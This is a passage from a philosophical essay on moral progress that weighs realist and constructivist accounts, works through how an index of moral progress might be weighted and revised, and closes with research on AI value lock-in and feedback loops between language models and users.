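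Constructivists, who hold that moral truths depend on people's attitudes or on what they could agree to, needn't choose between Huemer and Cofnas. They can say that slavery ended partly because it was unjust, and that it was unjust because enslaved people had every reason to reject it. On this view, the protests that Cofnas treats as mere self-interest are the kind of thing that ought to change a society's rules. So a constructivist and Cofnas can agree on every event in the history of abolition and still disagree about whether people learned anything moral from it.

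Realists can also explain why people have disagreed so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two replies, citing the philosopher Hanno Sauer: realism is compatible with disagreement, and all cultures may share the same moral foundations but apply them differently. These replies reconcile realism with cultural variety, but they don't strengthen the argument from convergence. Convergence is less surprising if cultures have always shared their foundations. Sarah McGrath, whom Sodoma cites, denies that realists must expect even fully informed and rational people to converge. But if realism predicts convergence less strongly, convergence is weaker evidence for realism.

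A numerical example shows how much these replies could weaken Huemer's argument. Suppose a reader is 50 per cent confident in realism and thinks the liberal trend had a 60 per cent chance of occurring if realism is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Learning of the trend should raise her confidence in realism to about 86 per cent, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86. If Cofnas then persuades her that the trend had a 50 per cent chance even if realism is false, her confidence should be only about 55 per cent.

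### What the history shows

Schwitzgebel suggests two signs that values are not drifting at random: societies rarely abandon certain values once they adopt them, and different cultures move in the same direction. In law, the abolition of slavery shows both signs so far, and women's suffrage does too, with few exceptions. A simple random walk is therefore a poor account of these changes.

But a change in values that began by chance might continue for a long time before it reverses, and two centuries of movement in one direction could be one such change. Comparing cultures helps, though cultures influence one another. In the nineteenth century, for instance, the British navy seized other countries' slave ships, and many new states later copied their constitutions from older ones. Similar laws in a hundred countries are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent discoveries would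 be.

Not every trend Huemer cited has continued since he collected his figures. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024. These counts make his remark that democracy seemed "poised to take over the globe" look premature, though they don't refute him, since he never claimed that progress was steady.

Even if values had moved in a clear direction, that wouldn't show that the direction was good. Schwitzgebel mentions François Kammerer's suggestion that history may have an arc that reflects the dominance of capitalism rather than morality. The evidence is good enough to reject pure chance as the explanation for changes in some values, but it doesn't show whether truth, self-interest or trade caused them. And even if Huemer is entirely right, he has supported including equality, dignity and non-violence on a list but hasn't given them weights.

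### Standards that may change

Buchanan and Powell call their account of moral progress provisional. People in the past made serious moral errors, often with great confidence, and Buchanan and Powell see no reason to think the present generation is free of the biases that misled earlier ones. Some of our values are therefore probably mistaken, and we can't identify them by how certain we feel. This is a strong argument against permanently fixing the entries or weights of an index.

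The argument that past moral errors should make us humble about our own values relies on a judgement about the past. Someone who thinks that values only drift can't say that slaveholders were wrong, only that their values differed from ours. To learn humility from their example, we have to trust our own view that slavery was wrong. We can coherently trust that view while suspecting that some of our other values are mistaken. Similarly, doctors who know that trials have discredited many old treatments can infer that some current treatments are useless too, while continuing to trust the trials.

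An index that changes with people's values can still go badly wrong. Suppose the builder judges each change by the weights people hold after it and adds up the results. When the country exchanges piety for liberty, the index rises by 0.30. Later its people return to the old values, and piety and liberty go back to 0.9 and 0.3. By the restored weights, this change is worth

0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.20.

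The index has now risen by 0.50, even though the country is back where it started. Price statisticians can make a milder version of this error when they link many short comparisons that use different baskets.

The solution is to recalculate every earlier score whenever the weights change. The builder can then compare 1600 with 2000 as easily as 1990 with 2000, provided she has the data. But she can't promise that her verdict will last. If she adds the treatment of farm animals to her index in 2030, decades that she used to count as progress may count as decline. Some verdicts are much less likely to be reversed than others. The verdict on piety and liberty changes as soon as liberty's weight drops below one half. It is hard to think of a well-argued revision that would make the abolition of slavery a loss.

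Anyone who revises an index of moral progress needs a way to tell a good revision from a change of fashion. *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* describes a common objection to caring what later generations will think of us: they will judge us as harshly as we judge our ancestors, and both judgements reflect only random change. This objection would be right if every revision counted as an improvement just because it came later. But people can revise an index because they have discovered a fact, noticed an inconsistency or finally listened to someone the rules harmed. They have no such reason if their values changed because a government banned the opposing books.

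Some lawmakers have tried to make a few values permanent and leave the rest open to change. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, but parliament can change most other provisions by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The drafters had seen how much harm a government could do by legal means, and they were confident enough about dignity to bind later generations to it.

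### Value lock-in

Later generations have usually been able to undo such decisions, but MacAskill (2022), in *What We Owe the Future*, warns that artificial intelligence could change this. Giving power to AI systems with fixed goals might cause what he calls value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. He doubts that any present society has the right values, so he wants people to keep exploring different moral views. He recognises the paradox that they may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for open debate, to prevent a worse lock-in.

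Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry in *ProgressGym* that language models which learn today's values will reinforce today's moral mistakes, so they propose a moving standard. They test whether AI systems can follow changing values, predict further changes and take account of their own influence on people, using texts from nine centuries and 18 language models of different historical periods. But a system could also follow and predict the past direction of a random walk, so these abilities would not answer Subhan's question of what made the change progress.

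In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues examine a loop in which models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back to users, whose writing then trains later models. In records of GPT use, they found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out, as their hypothesis predicts. If the loop is real, a system that tries to follow human values may partly be following its own earlier output.
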